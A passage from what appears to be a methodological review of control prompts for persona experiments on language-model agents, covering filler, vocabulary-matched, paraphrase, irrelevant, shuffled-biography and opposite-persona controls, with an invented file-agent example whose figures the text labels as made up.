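The channel used for each signal could also explain the results. A model that gives more weight to system prompts would look sensitive to identity, and one that gives more weight to user messages would look sensitive to opinion, even if the kind of information made no difference. The researchers therefore moved each signal to the other channel in two models, one of each type. Both effects remained significant (p < .001), so neither depends entirely on its original channel.

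An effect that is significant after the swap may still be larger or smaller than before, and the negative correlation across models depends on the effect sizes. The swap also left a difference in format. The identity text in Fu and colleagues describes a political group in the third person, while the opinion text is an emotional first-person account of the event.

For the file agent, a full swap needs four conditions. Suppose the invented rates are as follows:

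| | Filler | Persona | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 23% | 34% | 11 |
| User message | 22% | 29% | 7 |

The persona works in both channels, but better in the system prompt. A study that put the persona in the system prompt and the filler in the user message would have reported an effect of 34 − 22 = 12 points. Swapping the two would have given 29 − 23 = 6 points.

### How each mismatch shows in the results

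Most mismatches leave a pattern that one more condition can test.

| Mismatch | Pattern in the results | Condition to add |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Filler moves the outcome away from the untreated rate, and longer filler moves it further | Filler at half and double length |
| Position or channel | The gap between persona and filler changes when they trade places | Both texts in both places |
| Format | Commands fail to parse, or replies change layout, under only one text | Filler rewritten in the persona's format |
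| Repetition | The conditions start close together and drift apart during the episode | Filler repeated on the persona's schedule |
| Instruction in the filler | One filler moves the outcome in the direction its wording suggests, and others don't | A second and third filler |
| Contradiction | The control does worse than a prompt with the persona removed | Neutral content under the same headings |

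These patterns are only suggestive, because a real persona effect can also produce some of them. In the main *FinPersona-Bench* experiment, which covered 18 models, the difference in losses between agents with and without a repeated mandate grew 4.4-fold from the first quarter of a simulated crash to the last. *FinPersona-Bench* attributes this to the original mandate losing its influence over time. But the agents with the repeated mandate also received extra text at every step, and the placebo test covered only the market without a trend. Repeating boilerplate instead of the mandate at every step of the crash would show how much of the widening gap comes from the extra text.

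The mismatches also bias the estimate in different directions. An instruction hidden in the filler usually makes the persona look weaker, because the control already contains part of the treatment. A contradiction makes the persona look stronger, because it lowers the control's score. These effects can cancel, so a control that scores the same as the untreated baseline may still be influencing the model.

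## Building prompts matched on vocabulary

In the invented file-agent example, filler gave 23%, a vocabulary-matched text gave 31%, and the full persona gave 34%. The vocabulary-matched text contains the persona's cue words but assigns no identity, so most of the gap between filler and the full persona came from the cue words. How well such a text separates the effect of the words from the effect of the identity depends on how it is written.

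### How words affect a model by themselves

In psychology, priming is the effect of one word on the response to a later word. In repetition priming the later word is the same, and in semantic priming it is related, as "hospital" is to "doctor". *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) found semantic priming in GPT-3. In two of the prompt formats, the model was more confident that a string was a real word if a related word came before it.

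Ren and Wang (2026), in *Automatic or Controlled?*, tested how repeating words affects 15 models. Each model classified a series of nouns as living or nonliving. Every target word appeared four times, with 1 to 15 other words in between, and the score was log P(correct) − log P(incorrect). In all seven base models, which are trained only to predict text, the score rose by 5.04 to 6.89 between the first and fourth showing, regardless of how many words came in between. Instruct models, which are further trained to follow instructions, generally gained less. In five of the eight, the gain shrank significantly as the distance grew, and two did worse on the fourth showing than on the first.

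Agents normally run on instruct models, so a word in the system prompt may have little direct effect by the end of a long episode. This is another reason to repeat a control text as often as the persona.

Part of what looks like word priming may also come from the model's own earlier answers. When Ren and Wang hid those answers but left the repeated words in place, the base models kept only about 15% of their gain, and seven of the eight instruct models scored worse than at the first showing. An agent's transcript contains many of its own earlier decisions, so if a word in the prompt makes the agent ask for confirmation once, that request might make later ones more likely.

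A word's ordinary associations persist even when a prompt gives it a new meaning. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, told models that "doctor" meant "forest", then asked for a word related to "doctor". The control gave the same new meaning to a neutral word such as "class". Across many items, all 11 models had a weaker preference for the answer that fit the new meaning when the redefined word was one like "doctor" than when it was neutral. The experiment did not test personas, but its design is a good template for a lexical control because it changes one word, keeps both possible answers fixed and averages over several neutral words. The result also suggests that adding "you are not an auditor" to a control text would not cancel the associations of "auditor".

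Longer pieces of text can also shift a model's vocabulary. In Simons (2026), *Scaling In, Not Up?*, GPT-5 interpreted a footnote from a 1975 sociology paper 90 times, with and without a short paragraph of example interpretations in the prompt. The examples changed both GPT-5's readings and the words it used for them, and some of the resulting readings were strained. Because the examples supplied ideas as well as words, the experiment does not isolate the effect of vocabulary.

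Changing the vocabulary does not always matter. In *LUCA* (2026), agents have to work out the causal structure of synthetic organisms. Replacing invented gene names such as G001 with real ones such as TP53 made no measurable difference in any of eight paired comparisons, over 320 sessions. The names were assigned at random, so knowledge of the real genes had no bearing on the right answer. Vocabulary probably matters more when a word's associations bear on the outcome, as with "records" when an agent has to decide which files to delete.

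### Words that name the outcome

Some words in a persona are close to instructions. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced their personas with explicit orders, such as to spend at least 60% of actions on talking. The named action became more frequent in eight of nine combinations of order and game. A persona that "prefers learning through conversation" also mentions talking, and may make the agent talk more in the same way, without the agent taking on any character.

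Text added to a persona can determine the outcome regardless of the condition being tested. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) asked simulated users to decide whether to give a service fake information, with or without a link to a privacy policy. When the persona included priming text about security and privacy, at least 99 of every 100 agents gave fake information whether the link was there or not. When the priming text was about the scenario, all 100 did so without the link, but only 21 did with it.

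PsyAgentBench, the benchmark introduced in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, has a similar problem with its labels. One of its tasks adapts the Asch conformity experiment, in which several peers give the same scripted wrong answer about the length of some lines before the subject replies. With no persona, gpt-oss-120B never went along with the peers when the prompt described a routine group task. When the prompt named the experiment, it went along in 83.3% of trials on the textbook version of the task. Two Llama models conformed in under 1% of trials either way. gpt-oss-120B may have recognised a famous experiment and produced the famous result, or the word "conformity" may have worked as an instruction to conform. The paper leaves both explanations open and proposes giving the task an incorrect label to separate them.

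The personas in PsyAgentBench also overlap with the outcomes it measures. The Asch task measures whether the agent agrees with a group, and the agreeable persona "values group harmony highly" while the disagreeable one is "comfortable disagreeing with others". With the experiment named, the agreeable sentence raised conformity in Llama 3.3 70B from 0.4% to 46.2% on the textbook task. The disagreeable sentence eliminated conformity in all three models.

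The paper acknowledges this overlap and says the results may reflect instruction following rather than a simulated trait. It therefore describes them as effects of two particular sentences, not of agreeableness. Its design document specifies rewording the personas to test this, but that experiment had not yet taken place.

Overlap is a less obvious explanation for some of the other results. In a framing test, the model chose between a sure option and a gamble, and the score was how much more often it took the sure option when the prompt described outcomes as gains rather than losses. The disagreeable sentence changed this score from 0.619 to −0.319, although the sentence doesn't mention risk. But the prompt also named the study, so a model told to be comfortable disagreeing could have gone against the expected result.

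An agent's answer options are often tool names. If the tool for asking the user is called "confirm" and the persona "likes to confirm things", the shared word alone may raise the confirmation rate. Researchers can rename the tool in every condition to check whether the effect remains. In a study of the effect of a game's story rather than a persona, Wang and colleagues replaced action names such as "read" and "talk" with codes such as "ACTION_ALPHA", and the story's effect did not weaken. A judge model that scores transcripts may also react to persona words, but no control prompt can fix this because the problem is in the outcome measure.

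### Writing and checking the control

For the file agent, a researcher can build a vocabulary-matched control as follows:

1. List the persona's content words and count each one. Content words are nouns, adjectives, numbers and main verbs other than "be" and "have". "Auditor" and "auditors" count as the same word.
2. Mark the words that name the outcome or a tool, such as "ask", "confirm" or "delete", and those that come close, such as "cautious" and "careful". An outright order like "confirm before deleting" should usually come out of the persona, because a control that repeats it contains an order too.
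3. Write a coherent text that uses the listed words about something other than the agent. Keep their meanings the same. "Records" in a text about vinyl would match the spelling but not the associations.
4. Match the length, position and format, as with filler.
5. Compute the overlap between the two texts, and list the words that are missing.
6. Check fluency. A person should read the text, and a language model can score it by the average log-probability per token. A much lower score than the persona's suggests that the control is odd as well as different.
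7. Give the texts to raters who don't know which is which, and ask what role, character or instructions each one gives the assistant. Include the persona and the filler in the set. The control should do no worse than the filler.

Sentence form belongs in the fourth step because models tend to copy it. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) had seven base models complete a sentence that followed another one. When the first sentence was "The woman gave the man the book", for example, the models used its construction more often than when the first sentence had a different construction. Completions that copied the construction also reused more of the first sentence's words. The completions were short and the models had no instruction training, so the effect on an agent may be weaker.

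The raters have to judge the text's meaning because word counts don't measure it. A text might avoid "You are an auditor" and still imply it, for instance by thanking the assistant for last year's audit. The researcher can also ask the agent about its role in separate runs. If the agent calls itself an auditor when given the control text, the control has failed.

### The auditor prompt and its controls

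Here are the invented persona prompt and three controls in full. The last column repeats the invented confirmation rates.

| Condition | Text | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | You are a cautious records auditor. You have spent twenty years with the records of one company after another, and you are as patient with an old file as you are with a new one. Auditors who have worked with you would say that you are careful, and that you are fair to them all. | 34% |
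| Vocabulary-matched | You are connected to a shared drive. A magazine for auditors has a new article on the records of one company over twenty years. The article is careful and fair, if rather cautious, and a patient reader will find at the end of it a file of old records and a letter from an auditor. | 31% |
| Length-matched filler | You are connected to a shared drive. Copper is a metal with a reddish colour, and the Danube is a river that flows into the Black Sea. Honey is sweet because of the sugar in it, and the moon is a good deal smaller than the planet that it goes around about once a month. | 23% |
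| Identity without the cue words | You are the person who goes through the books of a firm and signs them off. That has been your job for two decades, and you give a faded page the same attention as a fresh one. Others in your profession trust you never to rush things, and they think that you treat everyone alike. | 25% |

Each text has 55 words and five punctuation marks, or 60 tokens if every word and mark is one token. The agent's tokenizer may give different counts.

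A count-weighted Jaccard similarity measures how much vocabulary two texts share. Let p(w) be the number of times word w appears in the persona text and c(w) the number of times it appears in the control. Then

J = Σ min(p(w), c(w)) / Σ max(p(w), c(w))

where both sums run over every content word in either text. J is 1 when the counts are identical and 0 when the texts share no content words. The filler and the identity text without cue words both score 0 against the persona.

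For the vocabulary-matched text, the counts are:

| Content words | Persona | Control | Smaller count | Larger count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| record, auditor | 2 each | 2 each | 4 | 4 |
| cautious, careful, patient, fair, old, new, file, company, twenty, year | 1 each | 1 each | 10 | 10 |
| spend, work, say | 1 each | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| article | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| connect, share, drive, magazine, reader, find, end, letter | 0 | 1 each | 0 | 8 |
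| Total | 17 | 24 | 14 | 27 |

So J = 14/27 ≈ 0.52. The score looks low because its denominator includes the ten words that the control adds. The control contains 14 of the persona's 17 content words (82%), a figure worth reporting next to J. The three missing words, "spent", "worked" and "say", seem unlikely to affect how often an agent asks for confirmation.

Neither figure reflects which words matter. A claim about a cautious character requires replacing "cautious" with "lengthy". This lowers J only from 0.52 to 13/28 ≈ 0.46, although it removes one of the words most likely to affect the outcome. The list of missing words is therefore more informative than the score.

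A replacement word should be about as common and as long as the original. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), a study of grammar in language models, uses substitute nouns and verbs that are within three characters of the original word's length and within one unit of its frequency on the Zipf scale. One Zipf unit is a tenfold difference in frequency. The same limits would suit a persona control.

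Jaccard similarity also ignores word order and synonyms. Pucci and her co-authors used it alongside measures of similarity in meaning and BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. Another option is TF-IDF, which gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) used TF-IDF for the opposite purpose, to choose role descriptions that were as different from one another as possible.

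The score also leaves out function words, which differ between the example texts. "You" appears seven times in the persona and once in the vocabulary-matched control. Some of the final 3-point difference between 31% and 34% could come from the repeated "you" rather than from the description of the agent. A better control would keep the word "you" ("You can find a magazine for auditors on the drive") without describing what sort of agent it is.

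### Rewrites, third-person descriptions and shuffled words

The vocabulary-matched text above is a coherent rewrite. Researchers could also describe somebody else in the persona's words or shuffle those words. Both give more overlap for less work, but they have worse faults.

| Control | Example | J | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent rewrite | The magazine text | 0.52 | Adds new words and a new topic |
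| Third-person description | "Ruth is a cautious records auditor. She has spent twenty years..." | 0.94 | Puts an auditor near the files |
| Shuffled words | "auditor with you patient the cautious..." | 1.00 | Makes no sense |

A third-person description keeps nearly all the wording and most of the grammar. Its only new content word is the name, which gives J = 17/18. But the agent has to infer how Ruth relates to its task. It may treat her as the owner of the files, expect her to inspect its work or imitate her. Any of these could raise the confirmation rate even though the agent was never told that it is an auditor. The third-person text may therefore act as a weak form of the persona, and using it as a control would hide part of the persona's effect. Saying that Ruth works for another company would reduce the problem, but the agent could still imitate her. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025),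 who studied persona prompts for 15 demographic groups in five open models, warn that the way a prompt assigns a role can significantly affect the results.

Shuffling the words of the persona prompt keeps the vocabulary identical but destroys the sentences. If the agent then acts differently, the cause may be the missing identity or the unreadable prompt. A model might also reconstruct the persona from the fragments, since "you", "cautious" and "auditor" are still there. Shuffled text is useful as an extra condition when the rewrite gives a surprising result, because shuffling adds no new topic. Scrambled or random vocabulary is also used for a separate purpose in the training data for control adapters.

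As with filler, it is best to write two or three coherent rewrites, each on a different topic, in case one topic has its own effect.

### Removing the words and keeping the disposition

The reverse test keeps the persona's meaning and changes its words. If the effect disappears, it depended on the original wording. The fourth text in the example, which gives 25%, does this for the auditor.

The rewrites by Wang and colleagues are the most detailed example of this test. Their agents investigated a disease outbreak, an IT fault or a diamond theft. All three games had four stages and the same four types of action: reading documents, talking to characters, running tests and moving between locations. Three models each played ten personas in seven scenarios per game, three times each, for 1,890 sessions. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much variation as the persona did in how often agents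 read, talked and tested.

To score a persona's consistency, the researchers measured 16 features of its behaviour and expressed each one relative to the average persona in the same game. The Behavioral Consistency Index is the mean correlation between a persona's profiles in the three pairs of games:

BCI = (r₁₂ + r₁₃ + r₂₃) / 3

A high score means the persona stood out in the same ways in every story. The index does not measure how strongly the persona affected behaviour within a single story.

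With 63 sessions per version, the collaborative persona's index fell from 0.22 to 0.01. Almost all of the fall came from one pair of games, the IT fault and the theft, where the correlation dropped from 0.76 to 0.22. The correlation between the outbreak and the IT fault rose slightly.

The amount of talking fell less than the index. Across the three games, agents talked 0.64 standard deviations more than average with the original persona and 0.20 more with the rewrite. The researchers report a 95% drop in the index, but about a third of the extra talking remained. The amount of talking is therefore a better measure than the index of whether a persona makes agents talk more.

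The rewrite also changed an instruction, in addition to the description of character. The reminder in the original prompt began "Start with conversations to get oriented", which is an order to talk. The reminder in the new prompt told the agent to "initiate through collaborative sense-making", which is hard to act on. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of losing an instruction from the effect of losing descriptive words.

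The other rewritten persona's goal is to "examine each available resource once", and its index fell from 0.862 to 0.370 (p < 0.0001 in a permutation test). The outbreak's correlation with the IT fault fell from 0.80 to −0.05, and its correlation with the theft fell from 0.91 to 0.34. The averages imply that the correlation between the IT fault and the theft hardly changed, from about 0.88 to 0.82. The persona's behaviour therefore seems to have changed most in the outbreak game.

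This second result calls for caution because elsewhere in the paper the researchers report an index of about 0.00 for the same persona with GPT-4o, the model they say they used for these experiments, and they don't explain the difference. They also don't print the second rewrite, so readers can't check whether it kept the meaning. The paper is better evidence that wording can have an effect than of the effect's size.

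A fairer reverse test would use several plain paraphrases and have raters confirm that each describes the same character. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) tried three versions of a persona for a native speaker of a language, two of which added that the speaker grew up with the language or currently uses it. All three versions produced text with less practical guidance on how to act than text generated in that language. Other differences, such as reduced emotional expressiveness, were weaker under one of the wordings. But every version kept the words "native" and "speaker", so the paper varied only the wording around the identity. Paraphrases of the auditor persona would have to replace the word "auditor" itself.

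### The vocabulary-trap hypothesis

A change in behaviour after a change in wording does not show what happened inside the model. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) proposes one possible mechanism, the vocabulary-trap hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, incidental words activate features associated with some subject area, and these features change the model's moral verdict or its reasons even though the morally relevant facts are the same.

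Researchers recorded which neurons were active as one model answered 54 moral prompts, and interpreted them using automatically generated descriptions of what each neuron responds to. Some of the most prominent groups of neurons matched the prompt's setting rather than its moral question. Sports-related groups were among the ten largest for 8 of 17 classic dilemmas and policy questions, perhaps because words like "rank" also occur in sport, though the researchers did not test this. The results show that the words and the neural activity occur together, but not that the activity affects the verdict. The study did not examine agents with personas.

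They do set out three tests, which would also work for the auditor prompt. The first is to run matched paraphrases repeatedly, with independent raters confirming that the relevant content is the same, and see whether the same neurons respond. The second is to check whether the verdicts change with the wording, under a scoring rule fixed in advance. For the file agent, the verdict would be the decision to ask for confirmation. The third is to alter the suspected features directly and see whether this removes the change in verdicts.

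### Few direct tests

Studies that compare a persona with a coherent text containing the same words but no identity are hard to find, and there may be none. Several published controls come close:

- *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* replaced facts about a persona with neutral questions and answers, including one about Antarctica. These matched the originals in length and chat format, but not in vocabulary.
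- *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared a survey persona with a prompt that kept the generic description of an adult American and dropped the attribute of interest. This control also drops the words for that attribute.
- *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) found that adding any of the tested personas reversed a model's choice in one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The study had no meaningless text of the same length, punctuation and position, and the paper acknowledges that it cannot separate the persona's meaning from the disturbance caused by extra text.

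Comparing several persona wordings does not replace a control matched on vocabulary. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* used 20 combinations of role descriptions and other prompt changes to check that its effects did not depend on one arbitrary choice, but it warns that a difference between two versions does not show which component caused it.

"Vocabulary-matched control" is not yet a standard term. Wang calls the comparison in an experiment with redefined words a neutral control, while PsyAgentBench calls its planned rewording a behavioural-phrasing ablation. These labels don't show which words a control shares with the persona, so readers need to see both texts.

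## Using other personas as controls

The filler and the vocabulary-matched text for the invented file agent give it no identity. Another approach is to give the agent a different identity, so that both prompts assign a character and only the character differs. Researchers have used four kinds of persona for this:

| Control persona | Example | Holds fixed | May add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the default role | "You are a supportive aide" | Having an assigned role, and the sentence form | Hints of rank or competence |
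| Irrelevant persona | "Your favourite colour is green" | Having a personal detail in the prompt | Associations of the detail, or a reason to refuse the task |
| Shuffled biography | Facts from many other characters' lives | The amount, format and general subject of the biography | Contradictions, and facts that also fit the real persona |
| Opposite persona | "You are a careless records auditor" | The sentence form, the role and the trait in question | An effect of its own in the other direction |

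Each control still has to match the real persona's length and position.

### Paraphrases of the default role

Most chat models behave like a helpful assistant by default, so telling a model that it is one should change little, and any change probably comes from the wording. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, used this idea as a control. They asked GPT-4 for 29 paraphrases of "helpful assistant", such as "supportive aide", "dependable underling" and "competent second-in-command". They put these and the original phrase into the sentence "You are a ..." and tested seven models, comparing the 30 phrases with 162 ordinary personas, including professions, religions and political figures.

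On every kind of test, results varied more across the ordinary personas than across the paraphrases, which mostly stayed close to the results with no persona. The widest spread was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where GPT-3.5's accuracy was 38.56 percentage points higher with its best persona, an asexual person, than with its worst, a person with a fascist ideology. But the gap between best and worst grows with the number of prompts. Even if all the scores came from the same bell curve, 162 prompts would span a range roughly 30% wider than 30 would. Comparing standard deviations, or using random subsets of 30 personas, would be fairer.

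The paraphrases alone also changed the results. Luz de Araujo and Roth gave the models questionnaires on seven attitudes, such as altruism and traditionalism. Answers differed significantly among the 30 paraphrases in 35 of the 49 combinations of model and attitude, and among the ordinary personas in 44. A significant difference between prompts is therefore weak evidence of a persona effect, since rewording "helpful assistant" often produces one too.

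The 30 prompts give a distribution of wording effects, and a persona has to stand out from it. To build such a distribution for the file agent, a researcher could expand each paraphrase to the length of the auditor prompt and run the same tasks with each. Suppose that each of the 30 texts gets 400 episodes, and that their confirmation rates average 22%, with a standard deviation of 3 points and a maximum of 28%. (These figures are invented, like the others for this agent.) The auditor's rate of 34% is then

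(34 − 22) / 3 = 4

standard deviations above the average. A rank is safer if the rates don't follow a bell curve. Let K be the number of control texts and b the number that score at least as high as the persona. If the persona were just one more wording, the chance of it ranking this high would be

p = (b + 1) / (K + 1)

Here b is 0, so p is 1/31, or 0.032. This is the lowest value possible with 30 controls, and reaching 0.01 would require 99.

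Part of the 3-point spread comes from chance rather than wording. With 400 independent episodes at a rate of 22%, sampling error has a variance of 0.22 × 0.78 / 400, which is 4.3 in squared percentage points. Subtracting this from 3² leaves 4.7, so variation due to wording has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The full 3-point spread is still the right one to compare the auditor's rate against, because that rate has sampling error too.

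A persona rate above that of every paraphrase doesn't show that the identity is responsible. The vocabulary-matched text mentions auditors without making the agent one, and its rate of 31% would also exceed every paraphrase. The text with the identity but no cue words had a rate of 25%, well within the paraphrases' spread. The paraphrase control therefore tests whether a prompt has a larger effect than rewording the default role would. A study about identity also needs the vocabulary-matched text and several wordings of the persona, because with only one wording it would compare 30 versions of the default role with a single version of the persona.

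The method assumes that the paraphrases mean the same thing, but those in GPT-4's list only roughly do. A "dependable underling" might well ask for permission more often than an "invaluable go-to person". Differences like this widen the distribution and make it harder for a real persona to stand out. Researchers can remove the doubtful phrases, but should do so before seeing any results.

The default role can also produce different results from having no role. When Luz de Araujo and Roth had GPT-3.5 rate tweets, it rated them as more racist with paraphrases of the default role than with no persona, and its ratings agreed less with human ratings. A study that used only the paraphrases as its baseline would have missed this shift.

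A spread of this kind can also serve as a threshold. For each category of persona, Luz de Araujo and Roth compared the standard deviation of refusal rates with the standard deviation among the paraphrases. The number of categories that varied more than the paraphrases ranged from four of twelve in GPT-4 to all twelve in one Mistral model. Ideologies, political figures and specific professions did so in all seven models. Some categories are small, and a standard deviation from four gender personas is only a rough estimate. Refusal rates also differed between near-synonyms among the ordinary personas. Gemma-7B refused 28.73% of requests as a "black person" and 3.00% as an "african american person", so a study's result for this group could have depended heavily on which label it used.

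### Irrelevant personas

An irrelevant persona gives the model a personal detail that should have no bearing on the task. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, used 12 names and six favourite colours. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks covering factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and defined robustness as the worst result among the irrelevant personas:

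robustness = minimum over p of [M(p) − M(no persona)]

where M is accuracy and p is one of the irrelevant personas. A perfectly robust model would score zero. In practice, irrelevant details often reduced accuracy in every model, and the largest drops were almost 30 percentage points.

The worst result among many personas tends to fall below the baseline by chance, even when no persona has a consistent effect. Suppose a name or colour randomly changes 10% of the answers on a 400-question task from right to wrong or wrong to right. Accuracy would typically move by about 1.6 points, and the worst of 18 such personas could easily land two or three points below the baseline. Chance could therefore explain many of the small drops, but not a 30-point drop.

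With drops this large, a study that used only one irrelevant persona as its control might have gotten its result because of which persona it chose. If that persona reduced accuracy by 20 points, an expert persona with no effect would look 20 points better than the control. Averaging over several irrelevant personas reduces this risk, and comparing each one with the untreated baseline shows whether any of them has a large effect.

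Researchers also have to judge what counts as irrelevant. Names suggest a gender and a region, and the 12 names came from a set chosen for its cultural variety. A favourite colour implies less, and arbitrary labels imply less still. *GPF-LIVENEWS* (Haque, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) uses arbitrary labels as a control in a protocol for testing how models explain news to different groups of users. Its prompts describe the user, for example as a Catholic or a veteran, rather than giving the model a persona. The random-label control replaces these identities with "Group A", "Group B" and so on. If replies differ as much between arbitrary groups as between real ones, the difference probably comes from the template or the metric.

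Haque and colleagues also correct for the variation between repeated replies to the same prompt:

S = max(0, D − N)

D is the average distance between replies to different identities, and N is the average distance between repeated replies to the same identity. The formula replaces negative values of D − N with zero, so its average over many cases will be above zero even if identity has no effect. Averaging D − N itself is better. For the file agent, N would be how much the confirmation rate varies between several batches run with the same persona.

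### Shuffled biographies

A shuffled biography replaces the facts about a persona's life with facts from other people's lives. This keeps the amount and style of biography but removes the particular person. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used this control together with neutral facts, which can show how much each kind of content adds.

The study gave a model 32 short questions with first-person answers about the life of a figure such as Darwin, without naming him. It then measured how this affected the model's internal response to two kinds of false statement. Darwin would have accepted some of them, such as the claim that light travels through an invisible aether, and would have rejected the others. The instrument was a truth probe, a simple classifier that the researchers had trained to tell true from false statements by a model's internal activity. For each kind of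 statement, they subtracted the average probe score with no facts in the prompt from the average score with the facts. The reported gap is

gap = (change for statements the person believed) − (change for statements the person rejected)

With 32 matching facts, the probe scores of Llama 3.3 70B fell by 0.50 for the believed statements and by 1.38 for the rejected ones, a gap of −0.50 − (−1.38) = 0.88. The gap is positive because the scores for Darwin's errors fell less than those for the other falsehoods, not because the biography raised them.

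The table gives average gaps over 15 historical personas. The shuffled biographies contain 32 facts drawn at random from the other 14.

| Facts in the prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral facts written by a GPT model | 0.33 | −2.24 |
| Neutral facts copied from Wikipedia | 0.36 | −0.16 |
| Shuffled biographies | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| The persona's own biography | 0.88 | 1.18 |

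On Llama, the gap of 0.88 splits into 0.33 from neutral facts in this format, another 0.34 from using biographies, and 0.21 from using the right biography. Shuffled facts produced about three-quarters of the full gap, and the gap was positive for all 15 personas. The matched facts still did significantly better than the shuffled ones (p < 0.001). Without the shuffled control, the whole 0.88 might have looked like an effect of simulating a particular person.

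In Qwen 3 8B, by contrast, the gap was positive only with the matched biography, so the effect depended on using the right person's biography. The paper's main-text conclusion that neither neutral nor shuffled facts reproduce the effect is accurate for Qwen but too strong for Llama. The sizes of the gaps aren't comparable across the two models because each model's probe has its own scale.

The Qwen results also show how much the choice of control can matter. Both sets of neutral facts were meant to be free of persona content, yet their gaps differ by more than 2, with standard errors of about 0.4. The matched biography adds 1.34 relative to the Wikipedia facts and 3.42 relative to the generated facts.

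The Llama figures are less certain. The 0.88 matches the paper's result for layer 30, but the paper also reports that at layers 24 to 30 the probe does no better than chance at telling true from false statements in chat format. The probe does work at layer 56, where the matched gap is 0.46. The same comparison at that layer would be better evidence about what the model treats as true.

Shuffling has two weaknesses as a control. Facts from 14 lives contradict one another, which raises the same problem as the mismatched profiles in *PsyAgent*. Some of the other personas are also similar to the target. The 15 personas include Thucydides, Herodotus and a generic Athenian chronicler, so a random draw of 32 facts for Thucydides would contain four or five from the other two on average. This overlap makes the real biography's contribution look smaller. For the auditor persona, researchers should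 not draw replacement facts from accountants or archivists. Taking all the replacement facts from one unrelated person would avoid the contradictions, but the result would then depend on who that person was.

### Opposite personas

If a trait affects an outcome, its opposite should often move that outcome the other way. Suppose the file agent asks for confirmation in 12% of episodes as a careless records auditor and in 34% as a cautious one. The two prompts differ in little except the trait, so the 22-point difference is good evidence that the trait matters. It doesn't show which of the two prompts changed the agent's behaviour. The filler rate of 23% is 11 points from each, which suggests that both did, by equal amounts. Had the filler rate been 33%, nearly all of the difference would have come from carelessness, and a claim that caution made the agent safer would have been wrong.

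Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?*, found both patterns when they gave every agent in a team high or low agreeableness. Each prompt listed seven adjectives, such as "very unkind" and "very uncooperative" for low agreeableness. In a bargaining task, GPT-4o agents reached agreement in 37% of runs without a personality, 71% with high agreeableness and 1% with low. The two personas moved the rate by similar amounts in opposite directions. The style of communication in the coding task changed on one side only. Questions, disagreements and suggestions made up 44% of GPT-4o's classified messages at baseline and 42% with high agreeableness, but 93% with low. (The rest were acknowledgements of what another agent had contributed.)

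Opposite personas often differ in more than the trait. "Unkind", "selfish" and "cold" are insults as well as descriptions of low agreeableness, and they may trigger responses that a model learned in safety training. Keluskar and colleagues therefore reworded the trait in more neutral language. They found that the loaded adjectives had made its effects larger, and that the remaining effect varied between models. "Careless" has the same problem for the file agent because it describes a fault, so "quick to decide" would be a fairer opposite of "cautious".

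A trait may also conflict with the task. An uncooperative negotiator might fail to reach agreement because it is in effect prompted to refuse. To test this, Keluskar and colleagues added a control in which they instructed agents to keep making proposals but never accept one. The disagreeable agents made counteroffers at close to the usual rate and then rarely accepted, but the control instruction didn't reproduce each model's behaviour in detail, so the researchers reject simple refusal as the explanation.

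The effect of low agreeableness depended on the task. On open-ended research tasks, the number of milestones that GPT-4o teams completed fell from 10.5 to 3.5, and Grok-3 and DeepSeek V3.1 also did significantly worse, while Claude Sonnet 4 did not. On coding tasks, only Grok-3 had a significant drop, from 14.4 to 10.9. The researchers suggest that code has to satisfy formal rules regardless of how rudely the agents talk to each other. GPT-4o completed 1.4 fewer coding milestones on average, and DeepSeek 1.9 fewer. These drops were not significant, but a test with only five coding tasks is too small to show that personality has no effect on coding.

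For a study of mixed personas in a team, the natural control is a team whose members all share one persona. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* made this comparison with agents that had to agree on labels for transcripts. Mixing neutral, assertive and empathetic agents delayed agreement in four of six models and did not reliably improve accuracy. In most conditions, a single agent did as well as the team or better.

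### What expert personas add to accuracy

Many prompting guides recommend telling a model that it is an expert. Tests of this advice mostly score answers to exam questions, so they measure a model's knowledge more than how an agent acts. They are useful here because they compare expert personas with no persona, with irrelevant personas and with experts in the wrong subject.

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) was an early large test. It tried 162 roles, a different set from the 162 personas above, on four families of open models with 2,410 multiple-choice questions. No role did significantly better than using no role. Roles that matched a question's subject beat roles that didn't by 0.4 percentage points, a difference that was statistically significant (p < 0.01) but too small to matter in practice.

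Zheng and colleagues also tried prompts such as "You are talking to a lawyer", which give the role to the user instead of the model. These did slightly better than prompts such as "You are a lawyer". The comparison is close to a vocabulary-matched control, and it provides no evidence that giving the model the role improves accuracy.

In their experiments, accuracy rose considerably when the correct answers were used to choose the best role for each question. This doesn't by itself show that personas help, because with 162 attempts at a question, random changes in wording will usually produce a right answer at least once. If each role independently had a 25% chance of being right, at least one would almost certainly succeed. Methods that chose a role without seeing the answers mostly did little better than picking one at random, as we would expect if much of the variation were noise.

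Luz de Araujo and Roth found small signs of a benefit from expert personas within narrow subjects. Averaged over their models, the psychologist persona ranked first on psychology questions, where the baseline with no persona ranked third. On law questions, the best law persona ranked just above the baseline. On health questions, the baseline ranked first, ahead of all 11 medical personas. It also ranked first across all subjects. Ranks don't show how large the differences were, and picking the best of several law personas favours the expert personas.

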